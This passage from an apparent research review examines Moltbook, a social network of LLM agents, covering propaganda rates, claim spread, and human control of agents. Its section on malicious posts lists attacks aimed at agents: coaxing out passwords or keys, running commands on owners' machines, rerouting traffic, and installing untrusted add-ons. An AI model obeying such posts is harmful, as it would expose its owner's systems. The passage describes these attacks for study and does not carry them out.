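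Some agents repeated themselves. Among agents with at least two such posts, 347 posted in only one community, and 71 of these mostly posted close variations of the same message. Another 239 posted in several communities, and 17 of these reused a message across them.

Political propaganda drew about eight comments per post, compared with seven for ordinary posts. Of the comments on propaganda posts, 69 per cent were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6 per cent were political propaganda, compared with 2.1 per cent under ordinary posts. Jose and colleagues see limited evidence that comments amplify propaganda. But a neutral comment doesn't show that an agent read the message and resisted it. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified comments across the site and found that 64.6 per cent had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

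The study measured how much propaganda agents produced. It did not check whether any post was true or follow messages over time, so it did not measure how much misinformation spread.

### Malicious posts and spam

A post can also harm an agent's owner without changing anyone's beliefs. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) examines 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and groups the malicious ones into 74 classes. These include attempts to obtain passwords or access keys and to make agents run commands on their owners' computers, send their internet traffic through outside servers, or install untrusted add-ons.

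10a Labs classified 18.28 per cent of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. About 70 per cent of these were in the manipulative category, which 10a Labs warns may be too broad. Its reviewers and the model also disagreed most often on this category. Malicious posts made up 1.48 per cent of all posts, and a security expert reviewed them by hand. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who used a different classifier and included comments, labelled 7.2 per cent of items malicious, so even the malicious rate depends heavily on the method.

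10a Labs also describes two spam campaigns that posted in short bursts, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. The counts of malicious posts and spam measure what agents could have read, not how many agents obeyed.

Most of the simulations could not have produced this kind of harm. Their agents can act only on the simulated platform, while an OpenClaw agent can install software. A false claim on Moltbook that an add-on is safe could do damage even if only one agent believes it.

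### How far a claim could travel

A search of arXiv found no study that follows a false claim or a correction across Moltbook, though one may exist elsewhere. The available evidence on how claims spread there is indirect and comes from studies of who replies to whom.

Conversations on the site are short. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that 93.8 per cent of comments in a two-week sample replied directly to a post. The other 6.2 per cent replied to a comment, so the average comment drew 0.062 replies. If that is treated as a reproduction number, each comment leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.062) = 1.07 comments, including itself. The sample contained only 11.6 per cent of the site's comments and favoured busy posts, so the exact figure is uncertain.

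Zerhoudi and colleagues found that no comment received a reply in 85.6 per cent of threads with comments. De Marzo and colleagues found this in 13.2 per cent of threads, but they looked only at threads with 25 to 99 comments, and most threads are far smaller. Even these larger threads were usually only three levels deep. Depth grew roughly as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1, where n is the number of comments, so a thread with ten times as many comments was about 13 times as wide but 1.3 times as deep.

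Agents also rarely reciprocate comments. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that only about 1 per cent of links between a commenter and a post's author ran in both directions during the first twelve days. Li also found about 1 per cent, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3 per cent over a longer period. The table uses the human figures that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite.

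| | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Links that run both ways | 1–3% | 22–60% |
| Threads in which the post's author comments | 8.6% | 30–40% (Reddit) |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% (Reddit) |

The human figure of 22 per cent is for people who follow each other on Twitter, which is a different kind of link from a comment, but the gap is still very large. Moltbook's near absence of downvotes differs from OASIS, where agents kept adding dislikes to comments that started with one.

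Attention is far more concentrated than posting. Price and colleagues measured both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all accounts have equal shares and approaches 1 when one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. Spam makes comment counts a worse measure of attention than upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues found that about half of all the comments in their dataset were on the 0.8 per cent of posts that bots had flooded.

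De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation could persist on Moltbook indefinitely and reach every agent through the hubs. They predict this from network theory and did not observe it. In a scale-free network, the average number of onward routes keeps growing with the size of the network, so in a large enough network even a tiny chance of resharing gives an R above 1. But they fitted distributions to comments per post and community sizes, not to the number of links each agent has.

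The theory also assumes that claims can travel both ways along a link, but most links on Moltbook run one way. An account that thousands of agents read can pass on a claim only if it picks up the claim first. Price and colleagues found that the accounts that commented most widely were largely separate from those that attracted the comments, and that only 27 per cent of accounts both posted and commented. Agents may read posts without commenting on them, but if comments are a fair guide to reading, a false claim that starts at a popular account on Moltbook can reach many agents, while a popular account is unlikely to pick one up from others.

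Claims can spread by copying even when reciprocity is low and threads are flat, because an agent can read a claim in its feed and write a new post about it without creating a reply chain. Li cites an early study in which about a third of all messages were duplicates of viral templates. A reply that disputes a post rarely gets a reply itself, and because most posts stop attracting comments within hours, a late correction would reach few participating agents.

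Disagreement may also be rare to begin with. Zerhoudi and colleagues' classifier found conflict in only 0.01 per cent of the relations between messages, but it was trained on human debates and may miss disagreement that agents express differently. Zerhoudi and colleagues also labelled 3.1 per cent of items as insulting or hateful, which is hard to reconcile with almost no conflict.

### How much people control the agents

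The main objection to treating Moltbook as a society of agents is that people may have written or directed much of its content. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no humans take part in the interaction. In the site's first days, however, a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues linked agents to 106,916 accounts on X, and nearly all of these accounts had only one agent. But 71 per cent of the accounts had a default picture and no description, so one person could own many of them.

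Li tried to separate human-prompted from autonomous activity by looking at when agents posted. An agent that follows the checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any moment. For each agent, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the times between posts divided by their average.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of agents |
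|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | human-influenced | 54.8% |

These shares apply to the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. The other 82 per cent had posted too little to classify.

The test has a serious weakness, because changes to the site could make a regular agent look irregular. The site went offline for about 44 hours in the middle of Li's two weeks. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except during the outage would have 73 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, with an average of 4.54 hours and a standard deviation of 4.62. Its coefficient of variation would be 1.02, so the test would classify it as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the outage. Then on 5 February the site shortened the interval between checks from a few hours to 30 minutes, which would make an agent that followed the schedule look even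 more irregular. Consistent with this, 39 to 48 per cent of agents looked autonomous in short periods after the outage, compared with 15.3 per cent over the full two weeks.

Irregular timing is not enough to identify a human, because automated accounts can also be irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study. Yet the typical gap between these agents' actions was under four minutes, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too short for a person. Unlike Li's figures, these include comments.

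Li relies on the outage to validate the method. All agents needed new access keys afterwards, and 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. Elsewhere, Li explains a high autonomous share in the days after the restart by claiming that autonomous agents returned first because they needed no reconfiguration. The two accounts contradict each other. If every owner had to renew a key by hand, the order of return may only show which owners were paying attention. Li also found no association between timing and the paper's other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional content.

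Li also traced six viral themes, including claims of consciousness and a joke religion about crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. However, Li could classify only four of the first posters by their timing. If 15.3 per cent of agents are autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴). The finding is therefore weak evidence that people started the themes.

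Other signs of human involvement are ambiguous. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often prompt their agents to post. But OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, so the pattern may also arise because some owners switch it off at night.

Timing cannot reveal the kind of control that matters most for misinformation. An owner could write "promote this claim" in the agent's personality file and never intervene again. The agent would post on schedule and appear autonomous, although a person chose its message. Researchers can't see that instruction or the owner's intention, so they can't tell whether a false post is disinformation. Li's 54.8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of human control, but such control is a real problem that no study has solved.

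### Using the site and simulations together

On Moltbook, researchers can observe what happens when owners, spammers and attackers all use the same network, a mix that few simulations include. Agents there also disappear quickly. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day study, 92.7 per cent of the agents that had acted at least five times had stopped at least two days before the end. A simulation that keeps the same agents throughout gives each of them more time to build trust, or to learn whom to distrust, than most agents on Moltbook had.

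Researchers can also use Moltbook to tell whether a simulation's failures come from LLM agents or from its settings. The simulated version of Voat lacked the few very active users who dominated the real forum. Moltbook has such accounts, so a network of LLM agents can produce them when its designers don't restrict how much each agent may post. However, some of these accounts are spam bots.

Researchers can't tell from Moltbook why a claim spreads. If fifty agents post the same false statement, they may have copied each other, they may share an owner, or they may run on the same model and have produced it independently. In a simulation, a control run in which the agents have no contact would show how much of this was copying. Researchers can also record which agents read a post and ignored it. Without a count of those agents, they can't calculate the chance that a reader passes a claim on.

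Claims on Moltbook could carry over into future models if AI companies use the posts as training data. When Brach and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Moltbook posts, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6 to 18.7 per cent. As a control, they trained the model on the same amount of Reddit data, and its score fell to 21.4 per cent, so most of the loss was not due to agents having written the posts.

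A simulation built to match Moltbook would combine some of the strengths of simulation and live observation. Researchers could run simulated agents on a mix of models, give them the site's own checklist, and check that their threads are as flat and their attention as unequal as on the site. They could then plant a false claim in the simulation and compare runs where the checklist includes an instruction to correct wrong posts with runs where it doesn't. Planting the claim on Moltbook itself would be more realistic, but it would expose the agents of thousands of owners who never agreed to take part.
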